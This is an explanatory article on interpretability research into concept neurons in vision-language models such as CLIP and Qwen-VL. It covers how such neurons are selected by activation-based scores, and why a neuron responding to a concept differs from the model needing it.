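# Concept neurons in vision-language models: how they are found, and whether they show how the model computes

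## What is a concept neuron, and what could it mean to localise a concept?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input, for instance to match photographs with captions or answer questions about a picture. It contains many small computing units called neurons, each of which produces a single number. In some neurons, often called concept neurons, that number rises sharply for one subject, such as written words, the food and clothing of one country, or an angry face. In a typical study, researchers switch off a small set of these neurons and check whether the model loses the corresponding ability. If it does, they might say they have localised the concept, meaning that they have found where in the network the model handles it. That claim can mean several different things, which need different evidence.

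### One dog, two kinds of model

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) separates contrastive vision-language models, which score how well an image and a text match, from generative ones, which write text about an image. The best-known contrastive model is CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021.

Suppose someone gives CLIP a photograph of a dog and a list of class names. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, describe what happens next in the versions built on a vision transformer. The image encoder cuts the photograph into non-overlapping patches and turns each patch into a vector, called an image token. It adds one extra learned vector, the class token. All the tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves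 information between tokens, and a feed-forward or MLP block, which transforms every token separately. A final linear projection of the class token gives the image's output vector. Meanwhile a text encoder turns "A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat" and so on into vectors in the same space. The model compares image $I$ with text $t$ by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

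CLIP predicts the class with the highest similarity, so it can predict "dog" only if that word is on the list.

A generative model does produce it. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen2.5-VL models consist of a vision encoder, a small "merger" network and a large language model. The encoder uses patches 14 pixels wide, and the merger combines each group of four neighbouring patches into one vector. A dog photograph 448 pixels square therefore gives 1,024 patches and 256 image tokens. These tokens simply take their place in the language model's context as if they were word embeddings, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains. The user's question ("What animal is this?") sits in the same context. The language-model part, or decoder, then writes its answer token by token:

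$$p(\text{answer})=\prod_j p(y_j \mid \text{image tokens},\ \text{question tokens},\ y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Most current large vision-language models have this encoder, projector and decoder design, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient to run.

The two kinds of model overlap. LLaVA-1.5, an older generative model, takes its vision encoder directly from CLIP, and Qwen2.5-VL's encoder goes through CLIP-style training before the developers train all the parts together. A "dog neuron" in a generative model could therefore be in either the encoder or the decoder, and its location affects what it can respond to. In these designs the encoder processes the picture without the question, so a neuron there can respond only to the picture. A neuron in the decoder might respond to the picture, to the word "dog" in the question, or to the answer the model is generating.

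Newer designs make the path harder to trace. In Qwen3-VL, information about the dog can enter the decoder at more than one layer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a mechanism that injects features from several encoder layers into corresponding decoder layers, and *Counting Circuits* (2026) specifies the first three decoder layers as the entry points.

### The neuron as a formula

In a transformer, "neuron" usually means one hidden unit of an MLP block. The block works on the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Call that vector $x$, leaving aside normalisation and bias terms. A neuron in CLIP's vision transformer has an input weight vector $w_{\text{in}}$ and an output weight vector $w_{\text{out}}$, and it contributes

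$$a\,w_{\text{out}},\qquad a=\sigma(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function (GELU in CLIP) and $a$ is the activation. Training fixes $w_{\text{out}}$, and after that the photograph can change only the multiplier $a$. When a researcher reports that a neuron responds to dogs, the report is about $a$. What the neuron does for the rest of the model depends on $w_{\text{out}}$ and on which later components are sensitive to that direction. Two neurons could have identical activations on every photograph ever taken and still push the output in opposite directions.

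Many current decoders use a gated version called SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write its activation as a product:

$$a=\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x),\qquad \text{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The neuron again contributes $a\,w_{\text{out}}$, but when the gate is open, the sign of $a$ now depends on $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$. If $w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x=3$ and $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x=2$, the activation is about 5.7, so the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector. If $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x=-2$ with the same gate value, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts that amount instead.

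Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, looked for decoder neurons that respond preferentially to questions about particular cultures. They recorded only the gate term and counted a neuron as active wherever that term was positive. This count cannot distinguish neurons that add their vector from neurons that subtract it. To switch a neuron off, they set the gate to zero, which removes the whole product, whatever its sign. Their selection step and their test therefore measure somewhat different things.

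A neuron also has a separate activation at every token position. The dog photograph alone gives each decoder neuron 256 activations. A neuron's response to the image is therefore a summary of many activations, and the researcher has to choose how to compute it. Zhao and colleagues used the share of tokens at which the gate was positive.

### From concept cells to multimodal neurons

The idea that one cell might stand for one thing comes from neuroscience. According to Nautilus, the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother, goes back to Jerry Lettvin of MIT in the late 1960s. The best-known evidence for anything similar came decades later, in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). The researchers recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, in eight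 patients with epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes in these patients to find the source of their seizures. In a morning session the patients saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In later sessions they saw three to eight new variants of whatever had produced a response.

Of 993 recorded units (a unit is one neuron, or several that the electrode could not separate), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. Eight of the 132 responded selectively to a person or object and also to its written name. One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a Catwoman costume and her written name. Quian Quiroga later called such neurons concept cells.

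Quian Quiroga and colleagues interpreted their results cautiously. Some units responded to two different people, and the researchers could find a picture that activated a cell in about half an hour. They reasoned that a cell that responds to one of roughly 90 pictures probably also responds to many things the patient wasn't shown. They also noted that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally still perceive images normally. Whether the brain needs a Halle Berry cell therefore depends on the task. It can see Halle Berry without that region, but it may well need the region to remember her, which is the role the researchers proposed.

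In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (March 2021) reported similar units in CLIP. Their Spider-Man unit responds to photographs of spiders and of people in the costume, to comic-book drawings, and to an image of the word "spider". They studied versions of CLIP that process images with a convolutional network, so their "neurons" are channels of its last convolutional layer, not the MLP units defined by the formulas.

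The evidence was mostly about what the units respond to. The researchers looked at the dataset images that activated each unit most, synthetic images optimised to activate it, and English words rendered as pictures. In a sample of 50 units, they judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), 18% responsive to several unrelated things, and 6% uninterpretable. They studied a few units in more detail. For a Donald Trump unit, they labelled about 650 images by hand across its whole activation range and found that over 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Images of Mike Pence activated the unit more weakly. This kind of analysis shows how often strong activations come from relevant images but, as the researchers point out, gives little information about how many relevant images the unit misses.

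Most of the people CLIP recognises have no unit of their own. The researchers also could not find a unit for San Francisco, although OpenAI said when announcing the work that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in the city. CLIP presumably holds this information in some other form, perhaps as a pattern across many units.

The most famous result was the typographic attack. A unit that responds to piggy banks also responds to a string of dollar signs, so the researchers laid dollar signs over photographs of other things. A classifier built on CLIP's units changed its answer to "piggy bank" in 36.4% of 1,000 test images. Adding the word "trash" changed it to "waste container" in 95.4%. The classifier also ranked "Chihuahua" first for a photograph of one, but when the researchers wrote "pizza" across the photograph eight times, the probability of "pizza" rose to 83.7%.

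This is better evidence than a gallery of images, because in some cases a unit's responses had suggested an error that nobody had asked the model to make. But it doesn't show that the unit caused the error, because writing on a photograph changes the activations of many units at once. The researchers also found several attacks by trying short class names, without looking at any unit. One of these, "shark", succeeded on 62.2% of images, more often than the dollar signs did.

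*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* contains one direct intervention. For each of several emotion words, Goh and colleagues took the image unit that seemed to contribute most, raised its activation while the model processed a blank image, and confirmed that the word's score rose. They did not report switching units off. They also worried that the term "concept neurons" would encourage people to overinterpret the findings, and preferred to think of the units as visual topic features.

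Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) soon took up the biological comparison. In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, they referred to concept cells in CLIP and compared a range of models with brain scans of five people. As a group, models trained on more than one modality matched activity in the hippocampus better than purely visual or purely linguistic ones, but no comparison between two individual models was statistically significant. The scans could not resolve single cells, so the study cannot show whether a unit in CLIP does the same job as a cell in the brain.

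### Responding, being needed, and doing a job

"We found the dog neurons" could mean at least three things. It could mean that the neurons respond to dogs, or that the model depends on them for tasks involving dogs. The strongest claim is that they carry out a specified step in the computation, such as combining evidence about ears and snouts to identify a dog.

A neuron can respond to a concept without the model needing that neuron, as an invented example shows. Let D be a neuron in a decoder that is highly active on every photograph of a dog and inactive on everything else. "D is a dog neuron" is then true as a description of its responses. Suppose that four other neurons behave in the same way, that each of the five adds 2 points to the score for "dog", and that the model answers "dog" whenever this score is at least 6. Switching off D alone lowers the score from 10 to 8, and the model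 still answers "dog". Switching off all five would lower the score to 0 and ruin the answer, so the model can need a set of neurons without needing any single member. Something like this seems to be common in CLIP, where Gandelsman and colleagues report that many neurons encode the same concept and that others compensate for the loss of any one.

Suppose now that D has no duplicates and a different output vector. On dog photographs, the rest of the network gives "dog" 7 points and "wolf" 9, and D subtracts 4 from "wolf", so the model correctly answers "dog", by 7 to 5. Without D, it answers "wolf". Removing D changes nothing on cats and cars, because D is inactive there. The model needs D to answer "dog", but only because D lowers the score for "wolf"; D adds nothing to the score for "dog". The researcher, seeing that D responds only to dogs and that removing it damages only answers about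 dogs, might well wrongly conclude that D supplies the model's evidence that the animal is a dog.

Raising D's activation on a blank image, as Goh and colleagues did with their emotion units, would expose the mistake, because the two accounts predict different results. If D supplied evidence for "dog", the score for "dog" should rise. In the invented network, the only effect would be a lower score for "wolf".

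Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinctions in general terms in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. A network may represent information that plays no part in its behaviour, and a component's effect on behaviour may fit several accounts of its role. They suggest that researchers choose between these accounts by first stating the operation they think the component performs, then working out which downstream quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

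The middle claim also needs care, because experiments rarely show that a component is strictly necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a component as necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. If removing some neurons lowers accuracy on dog questions from 90% to 80%, those neurons matter, but most of the ability remains without them.

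### Why "sparse" needs a number

Papers on concept neurons often call their findings sparse, which can mean two things. One is that each neuron responds to few inputs, as in the 2005 brain recordings, where the responsive units reacted to an average of 2.8% of the pictures. The other is that few neurons respond to each concept. Neither implies the other. For example, a neuron that responds to 2% of images could be one of thousands that respond to the same 2%.

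The second meaning matters more for localisation, and it covers anything from a few neurons to thousands. Goh and colleagues built a classifier for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using an average of three CLIP units per category. The right category was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which they called poor by modern standards but surprising for so few units. Zhao and colleagues selected the top 1% of decoder neurons for each culture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of their three models, the decoder has 28 layers of 18,944 neurons, or 530,432 in all. The top 1% is therefore about 5,300 neurons. A person can inspect three units and all their weights in an afternoon, but 5,300 neurons could serve many different functions, including some that have little to do with the culture.

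A percentage of neurons is also ambiguous unless the total is specified. Two of the Qwen3-VL models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the available MLP blocks, so 1% of all their neurons is not the same number as 1% of the neurons that took part in an answer.

The size of such a set also isn't a discovery about the model, because the experimenter chooses the cutoff, as Zhao and colleagues say. Any ranking has a top 1%, even a ranking of neurons by their response to an arbitrary set of photographs. It would be more informative to know how the damage grows as the cutoff moves from 0.01% to 0.1% to 1%, and whether the same number of randomly chosen neurons would cause the same damage.

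One percent also does not seem very small for a single concept. Zhao and colleagues studied 25 cultures, and if each had its own separate 1% of the decoder's neurons, these cultures alone would occupy a quarter of them. All other concepts, such as dogs, verbs and arithmetic, would have to fit into the rest, unless the same neurons take part in many concepts.

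## How are neurons picked out by what they respond to?

In most studies, researchers choose inputs that contrast the concept with alternatives, record every neuron's activations on them, score each neuron based on its activations, and keep the highest-scoring fraction, such as the top 1%. Each step involves choices, and researchers who make different reasonable choices can end up with different neurons from the same model.

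### Choosing inputs and recording activations

To find culture neurons, Zhao and colleagues took their inputs from CVQA, a benchmark of questions about pictures in which each question is tagged with a country and language, such as "Ireland–Irish". They used the English translations for all cultures, because questions in Irish might have led them to neurons for the Irish language rather than for Irish culture. They used about half of the questions (5,178) to find neurons and the other 5,196 to test what happened when they switched those neurons off.

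Each culture was compared with the other 24, with no neutral condition, so the mix of topics matters. If the Irish questions included more landmarks than the rest, a neuron that responds to landmarks in general could be mistaken for one that responds to Irish culture.

Zhao and colleagues recorded activations only on questions that the model answered correctly, to reduce noise from failures. Since the questions are multiple-choice, some of these answers were presumably lucky guesses. Using only correct answers also leaves little data where a model performs poorly. Pangea-7B, one of their three models, answered only 22% of the Japanese identification questions correctly, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that this explains the odd results for its Japanese neurons.

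As the response of neuron $n$ to concept $c$, they used the share of tokens with a positive gate, known as the activation probability:

$$P_n^{(c)}=\frac{\text{tokens in inputs about } c \text{ on which neuron } n \text{ is active}}{\text{all tokens in inputs about } c}$$

The count includes image and text tokens but excludes padding and special markers. Suppose a picture of a stew takes up 256 tokens, and the question and answer options take up another 44. A neuron that fires only on the three tokens that spell the stew's name has an activation probability of 1%, so a neuron can have a low activation probability even if it reliably fires every time the name appears.

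### Four scores, four different winners

The simplest score is the activation probability itself, which Zhao and colleagues call LAP:

$$\text{LAP}(n,c)=P_n^{(c)}$$

LAPE, or language activation probability entropy, comes from research on text-only language models. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced it to find neurons for particular languages, using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. They rescaled each neuron's activation probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then computed the entropy, a measure of how evenly the total is spread:

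$$\tilde P_n^{(c)}=\frac{P_n^{(c)}}{\sum_{c'}P_n^{(c')}},\qquad \text{LAPE}(n)=-\sum_{c}\tilde P_n^{(c)}\log \tilde P_n^{(c)}$$

Entropy ranges from zero, for a neuron that fires for only one concept, to $\log K$, for a neuron that fires equally often for all $K$ concepts. This method therefore selects the neurons with the lowest entropy.

The mean activation difference (MAD) compares a neuron's average activation for one concept, $M_n^{(c)}$, with its average for the others:

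$$\text{MAD}(n,c)=M_n^{(c)}-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c'\neq c}M_n^{(c')}$$

Zhao and colleagues added a score of their own, which takes the gap between a neuron's top concept and the runner-up. If $P_n^{(1)}$ and $P_n^{(2)}$ are the neuron's two highest activation probabilities, then

$$\text{ConAct}(n,c)=\begin{cases}P_n^{(1)}-P_n^{(2)} & \text{if } c \text{ is the neuron's top concept}\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

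Zhao and colleagues called this score CAS in their first preprint and renamed it the Contrastive Activation Margin, or ConAct, in the version they published in March 2026.

An invented example shows how far these scores can diverge. The aim is to find the best neuron for concept A. Four neurons fire on the following percentages of tokens for concepts A, B, C and D. Every firing has size 1, so a neuron's average activation equals its activation probability. The table gives LAP, MAD and the margin in percentage points, and entropy with natural logarithms.

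| Neuron | A | B | C | D | LAP | MAD | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 60 | 58 | 57 | 57 | 60 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.386 |
| X | 30 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 18.3 | 5 | 1.119 |
| Y | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 1.003 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

LAP picks W because it scores neurons only by how active they are. W fires on most tokens whatever the concept, and it may do some general job needed for every picture.

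MAD picks X because it scores a neuron by how far its response to A is from its average response to the other concepts. X fires far less often for C and D than for A, which lowers that average, so X gets the highest score even though it hardly distinguishes A from B. X might respond to something that A and B have in common.

Y has the larger margin, because only the closest competitor counts. The score therefore depends heavily on which concepts are on the list. If the researcher had left out B, X's margin would have been 25 points, well above Y's. Closely related concepts cause the same problem. CVQA has two Ethiopian groups, Amharic and Oromo, and a neuron that responded equally to both would have a margin of zero for either. Zhao and colleagues avoided some of these cases by pooling the Indian groups, the Indonesian groups and the Spanish-speaking groups.

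ConAct also assigns each neuron to at most one culture, so the sets for different cultures cannot overlap, even if the model uses many of the same neurons for several cultures.

Entropy selects Z because it measures how concentrated the neuron's firing is, not how often it fires. Z could be an excellent find, like the neuron for the name of the stew. It could also be noise, because Z fires only ten times in a sample of 1,000 tokens about A, and all ten might come from one photograph.

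Besides taking the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, Tang and colleagues therefore required each neuron to exceed a minimum activation probability for at least one language. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that such a filter is needed because neurons that are almost always inactive trivially get low entropy.

The usual threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. In LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model that Tang and colleagues studied, it was 0.515. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports 0.531 and 0.554 for two other models. At these values, a neuron qualifies only if it fires on more than half of all tokens in at least one language. Of the four invented neurons, only W, the least selective, passes a threshold of 0.515. The filter is meant to exclude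 Z, but it also excludes X and Y.

Zhao and colleagues applied the same percentile rule in their version of LAPE. From the neurons that passed, they formed a pool of low-entropy neurons, then chose those that fired most often for each culture. So Z would normally drop out there too, and two studies that both report using LAPE may not use quite the same procedure.

Low entropy also doesn't mean a neuron has a single preferred concept. A neuron that fires on 50% of tokens for A, 50% for B and none for C or D has an entropy of 0.69. It ranks as more selective than Y, although Y fires six times as often for A as for anything else. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) makes the same point about languages: a neuron that several languages share still counts as specific to them if its entropy is low.

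This affects how to interpret the number of neurons found. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found 836 neurons for English and between about 5,000 and 6,200 for each of six other languages. They speculated that English needs fewer neurons because it is the model's dominant language. But perhaps the neurons that process English also fire often for French and Spanish. Their entropy would then be high and LAPE would not select them, so the score cannot show whether English uses few neurons or shares many with other languages.

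The paper by Zhao and colleagues defines MAD in two ways. The appendix uses the signed difference between average activations, as in the formula above. The main text uses activation probabilities and takes the absolute distance from the average over all concepts, $|P_n^{(c)}-\bar P_n|$. Both definitions rank the four invented neurons in the same order. But a fifth neuron might fire on 5% of tokens for A and 40% for each other concept. Its absolute distance from its own average would be 26 points, against 14 for X, so the main text's definition would rank it first for A even though it fires unusually rarely when A appears. Such neurons might be worth studying, but few readers would expect them in a set of neurons that respond to A.

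The activation probabilities of real neurons usually vary less across concepts than those of X or Y. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's activation probability varied across the 25 cultures in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The standard deviation was 1.5 percentage points on average, close to W's 1.2 points. In 12.3% of neurons, it was larger than the neuron's own average activation probability. No neuron had a standard deviation above 17.1 points, so these neurons must all have fired on fewer than 17.1% of tokens on average. Zhao and colleagues introduced the margin because of these neurons, whose large differences from the average might come from general variability rather than a preference for one culture. In LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, another of their models, only 148 neurons (0.03%) had a standard deviation larger than their average.

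### A localizer borrowed from brain imaging

When the input categories are few and well controlled, researchers can directly account for how much a neuron's responses vary. Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* with a functional localizer, a fixed contrast between kinds of stimuli that brain researchers use to find a specialised region. They took the localizer from a 2016 brain-imaging study of the visual word form area, a region on the left side of the brain that specialises in recognising written words. They showed the model Qwen2-VL-72B images of written words, scrambled words, faces and objects, then calculated a t-statistic for each unit, comparing its responses to words with its responses to the other three categories.

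A t-statistic is a difference between averages divided by a measure of its uncertainty. In one standard form, known as Welch's, it is

$$t=\frac{\bar a_{\text{words}}-\bar a_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s^2_{\text{words}}}{n_{\text{words}}}+\dfrac{s^2_{\text{other}}}{n_{\text{other}}}}}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average response to a group of images, $s^2$ the variance of the responses and $n$ the number of images. Suppose that each group has 100 images. A neuron that averages 2 for words and 1 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, has a t-statistic of 14.1. Another neuron averages 6 for words and 3 for the rest, but with a standard deviation of 6, and its t-statistic is only 3.5. The first neuron ranks higher although its difference is smaller, because the t-statistic rewards consistency.

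The choice of controls matters at least as much as the formula. Researchers use scrambled words to rule out units that respond only to the visual features of print, but this may fail if they pool scrambled words with the other controls, faces and objects. For example, a unit that responds with 10 to words, 10 to scrambled words and 0 to faces and objects averages 3.3 across the controls if the categories are equal in size. It gets a large t-statistic even though it responds equally to words and scrambled words. MAD has the same weakness with neuron X. The remedy, as in ConAct, is to require the unit to respond more to words than to each control category separately.

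Honarmand and colleagues ranked the units and switched off more and more of them from the top down, until the model scored below 65% on a test of telling real words from invented ones. That level is one standard deviation below the human average. In the MLP layers of this decoder, they reached it after switching off about 6.89% of the units. Comparing this figure with the 1% in the culture study doesn't show whether reading needs more neurons than Irish culture, because the 1% was fixed in advance, while the 6.89% depends on the score chosen as the cutoff. The procedure also guarantees damage on the words used to set the cutoff, so the informative tests are those on other words and other tasks.

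### Starting from the neuron

Researchers can also start with a neuron and search for a concept that describes it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this search for convolutional image classifiers, where a unit's grid of activations shows where in the picture it responds. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

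For each unit $k$, they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, and enlarged the grid to the size of the picture. The area above the threshold, $M_k(x)$, is the part of image $x$ that the unit highlights. They compared it with the area $L_c(x)$ that people had labelled with concept $c$, using the intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

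A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04, and it was named after the concept with the highest ratio. This threshold is low. If the highlighted and labelled areas are the same size, an overlap of 8% is enough to exceed it, so more than 90% of what a "lamp detector" highlights may be something other than a lamp. The threshold can also rule out very common concepts. When a unit highlights 0.5% of the image area and a concept covers more than an eighth of it, the ratio cannot reach 0.04 even if every highlighted pixel lies on the concept. However, Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

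In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, human raters judged 71% of the automatic labels to be descriptive, compared with 91% of the labels that people had written. These percentages cover only the 194 units, out of 256, that people could interpret.

*Network Dissection* also tested whether single units match nameable concepts better than random mixtures of units do. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that layer, replacing each with a mixture of all of them. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. This suggests that training had aligned many nameable concepts with single units in that network. It does not show that every concept has its own unit, or that modern transformers work the same way.

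Network Dissection can give a unit only names that are in Broden. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for labelled images by using CLIP as the judge. Their method has three steps:

1. CLIP scores every image in a large unlabelled collection against every word on a list. Their usual list was the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The researcher runs the network under study on the same images and records each neuron's average activation on each one.
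3. The neuron gets the word whose CLIP scores best match its own pattern of activations.

The meaning of "best match" turned out to be important. Plain cosine similarity worked badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. The best of the four measures they tried was a softened version of

$$\log p(t\mid B_k)-\lambda \log p(t)$$

where $B_k$ is the set of images that activate neuron $k$ most, $t$ is a candidate word and $\lambda$ is an adjustable weight. The first term favours words that fit those images, and the second penalises words that fit almost any image, such as "picture". The softened version lets images belong to $B_k$ to different degrees.

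Each neuron in a classifier's output layer stands for one category, so its correct name is known. Given the same list of concepts, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of 267 such neurons and Network Dissection for 44%. Neurons inside a network have no known correct names to check against. Oikarinen and Weng judged their descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

Using CLIP as the judge is a particular problem when studying CLIP itself. Writing on a photograph can mislead CLIP, so a neuron that responds to the written word "pizza" and one that responds to the food could both be named "pizza".

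More recent methods try to make the descriptions richer and to check them. Older methods name every neuron, even those with no clear preference, so in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) first drop any neuron whose 99th-percentile activation is too low relative to its median. They then cluster the image regions that most activate each remaining neuron and name each cluster separately, so a neuron may have several concepts. Finally, they use an image generator to produce pictures from each proposed name and check whether those pictures activate the neuron.

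For one neuron in an image classifier, the method produced the names "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Pictures of the first activated the neuron 98% of the time, and pictures of the second only 26%. Averaged over neurons in the second-to-last layer of another classifier, the rate was 86% for the new method and 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this advantage probably arises because the new method discards names that fail the same kind of test. Ji and colleagues worked with ImageNet classifiers, not vision-language models, but making new images would also be useful for CLIP.

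### Separating a colour from its name

Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, built images to separate written colour words from the colours they name. They used the Stroop test, a psychology experiment in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Each of their 495,000 images showed one of 11 colour names in a font of a second colour on a background of a third, such as the word "red" in green on yellow. No image therefore showed a colour word together with the colour it names, as ordinary photographs can.

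CLIP failed the test badly. When the word was on a white background, CLIP chose the font colour for 16.7% of images and the colour the word named for 81.1%. On coloured backgrounds, it chose the font colour for only 2.4%.

Arias and colleagues then looked for neurons (again channels of a convolutional encoder) that might explain this. For each neuron they took the $N$ images that activated it most, with activations $w$, and measured how much of the total activation came from images with a particular colour label $c$:

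$$f_c=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N_c} w_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} w_l}$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of top images with that label. They calculated this separately for the written word, the font and the background, and sorted the neurons into five types. Colour neurons respond to a colour in the font or the background. Colour-word neurons respond to one written colour name, whatever its font. Multimodal colour neurons respond to a colour in the written word, the font and the background. Any-word neurons respond to any writing. The fifth type responds weakly to these images, with a maximum response less than half of what ImageNet photographs produce.

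Colour neurons were common in the early layers, and colour-word neurons became more common in deeper layers. This fits the tendency to read the word and ignore the ink's colour, but Arias and colleagues did not switch off any neurons to test the connection.

They also found multimodal colour neurons in fairly early layers, which surprised them because earlier work had found multimodal neurons only in deep layers. This finding needs some caution, partly because multimodal neurons are harder to classify clearly than neurons that respond only to the word. No image contains red in two roles, so the shares for the written word "red", red font and red background can add up to at most 1. A perfect multimodal neuron for red would therefore score about 0.33 on each, compared with about 0.09 for a neuron that ignored colour, while a neuron that responds only to the word can score up to 1 on the word.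 The criteria for the multimodal type require a "high" index in each role but don't give a number. A neuron in an early layer also responds to only a small part of the image, so it might be reacting to the shape of a letter rather than the whole word.

### Whether the scores agree

The many available scores may not rank neurons in a similar order. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025), presented at a neuroscience conference, compared four measures of face selectivity in VGG-16, a convolutional model trained to recognise both faces and objects. VGG-16 handles only images, so the results may not carry over to vision-language models. It was useful for the comparison because earlier work had already identified units whose removal damaged face recognition in particular.

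One measure selected units that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to other images. Another, d-prime, divides the difference between the average responses by the spread of the responses. The other two were statistical tests. One compared ranks, and the other was a t-test that a unit had to pass against each of several non-face categories separately, which avoids the pooling problem.

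The twice-as-strong rule labelled up to 20% of individual units as face-selective, while the other three measures labelled at most 3%. When Lado and Dobs combined all the units of a convolutional channel into one response, d-prime selected the most channels, up to 35%. Taking the average of the units' responses produced fewer selective channels than taking the maximum.

They also ranked the channels of the last convolutional layer by how much damage removing them caused. None of the four measures came close to reproducing that ranking. The best was the twice-as-strong measure, whose rank correlation with the damage ranking was 0.29 in absolute value, accounting for about 8% of the variation in ranks. The other three resembled one another more than they resembled the damage ranking. At least in this network, selectivity is a poor guide to importance.

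Yet Lado and Dobs found that simple classifiers trained to tell 100 people apart had very similar accuracy whichever measure was used to choose their 96 channels. They conclude that the measures capture comparable information about faces. Another possible explanation is that this information is spread so widely that almost any 96 channels would give similar accuracy. Other researchers have found face-selective units in untrained networks, so a network may have such units without having learned to use them.

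In the culture study, too, the choice of score changes which layers seem to contain the culture neurons. In LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, Zhao and colleagues found that LAP and LAPE selected neurons mainly in the first and last layers. MAD concentrated on layers 15 to 24, while the margin selected more neurons from layers 0 to 6. Researchers who each used only one of these scores could therefore have reached different conclusions about where this model handles culture.

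## How are neurons picked out by what they do to the output?

A neuron's effect on the answer depends on both its activation and its output vector, but scores based on activations leave out the vector. Researchers can account for both by ranking neurons by their contribution, which is how much each one raises or lowers the score of a particular answer.

### From activation to contribution

To choose the next token, a decoder compares the residual stream at the last position with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the unembedding vector. Since the residual stream is a sum, each neuron directly supplies part of each token's score. Leaving aside the final normalisation, a neuron with activation $a$ at the last position adds

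$$c(v)=a\,(w_{\text{out}}\cdot u_v)$$

to the score of token $v$, where $u_v$ is the token's unembedding vector. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, call this direct vocabulary projection. The term in brackets measures how well the neuron's output vector matches the token's direction.

Three invented neurons show how far activation and contribution can diverge:

| Neuron | Activation | Match with "dog" | Added to the score for "dog" |
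|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Q | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| R | 5 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

A ranking by activation puts R first, although R is the only one of the three that lowers the score for "dog". It puts Q last, although Q's two minus signs cancel, so Q raises the score almost as much as P does. A neuron like Q is possible in a gated decoder but not in CLIP, where the GELU function never falls below about −0.17.

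Scores based only on the gate, such as those Zhao and colleagues used to find culture neurons, also don't capture the sign of a neuron's output. A neuron with the same gate values and output vector as Q, but an activation of 0.5, would get the same selectivity score as Q, even though it would lower the score for "dog" by 0.4.

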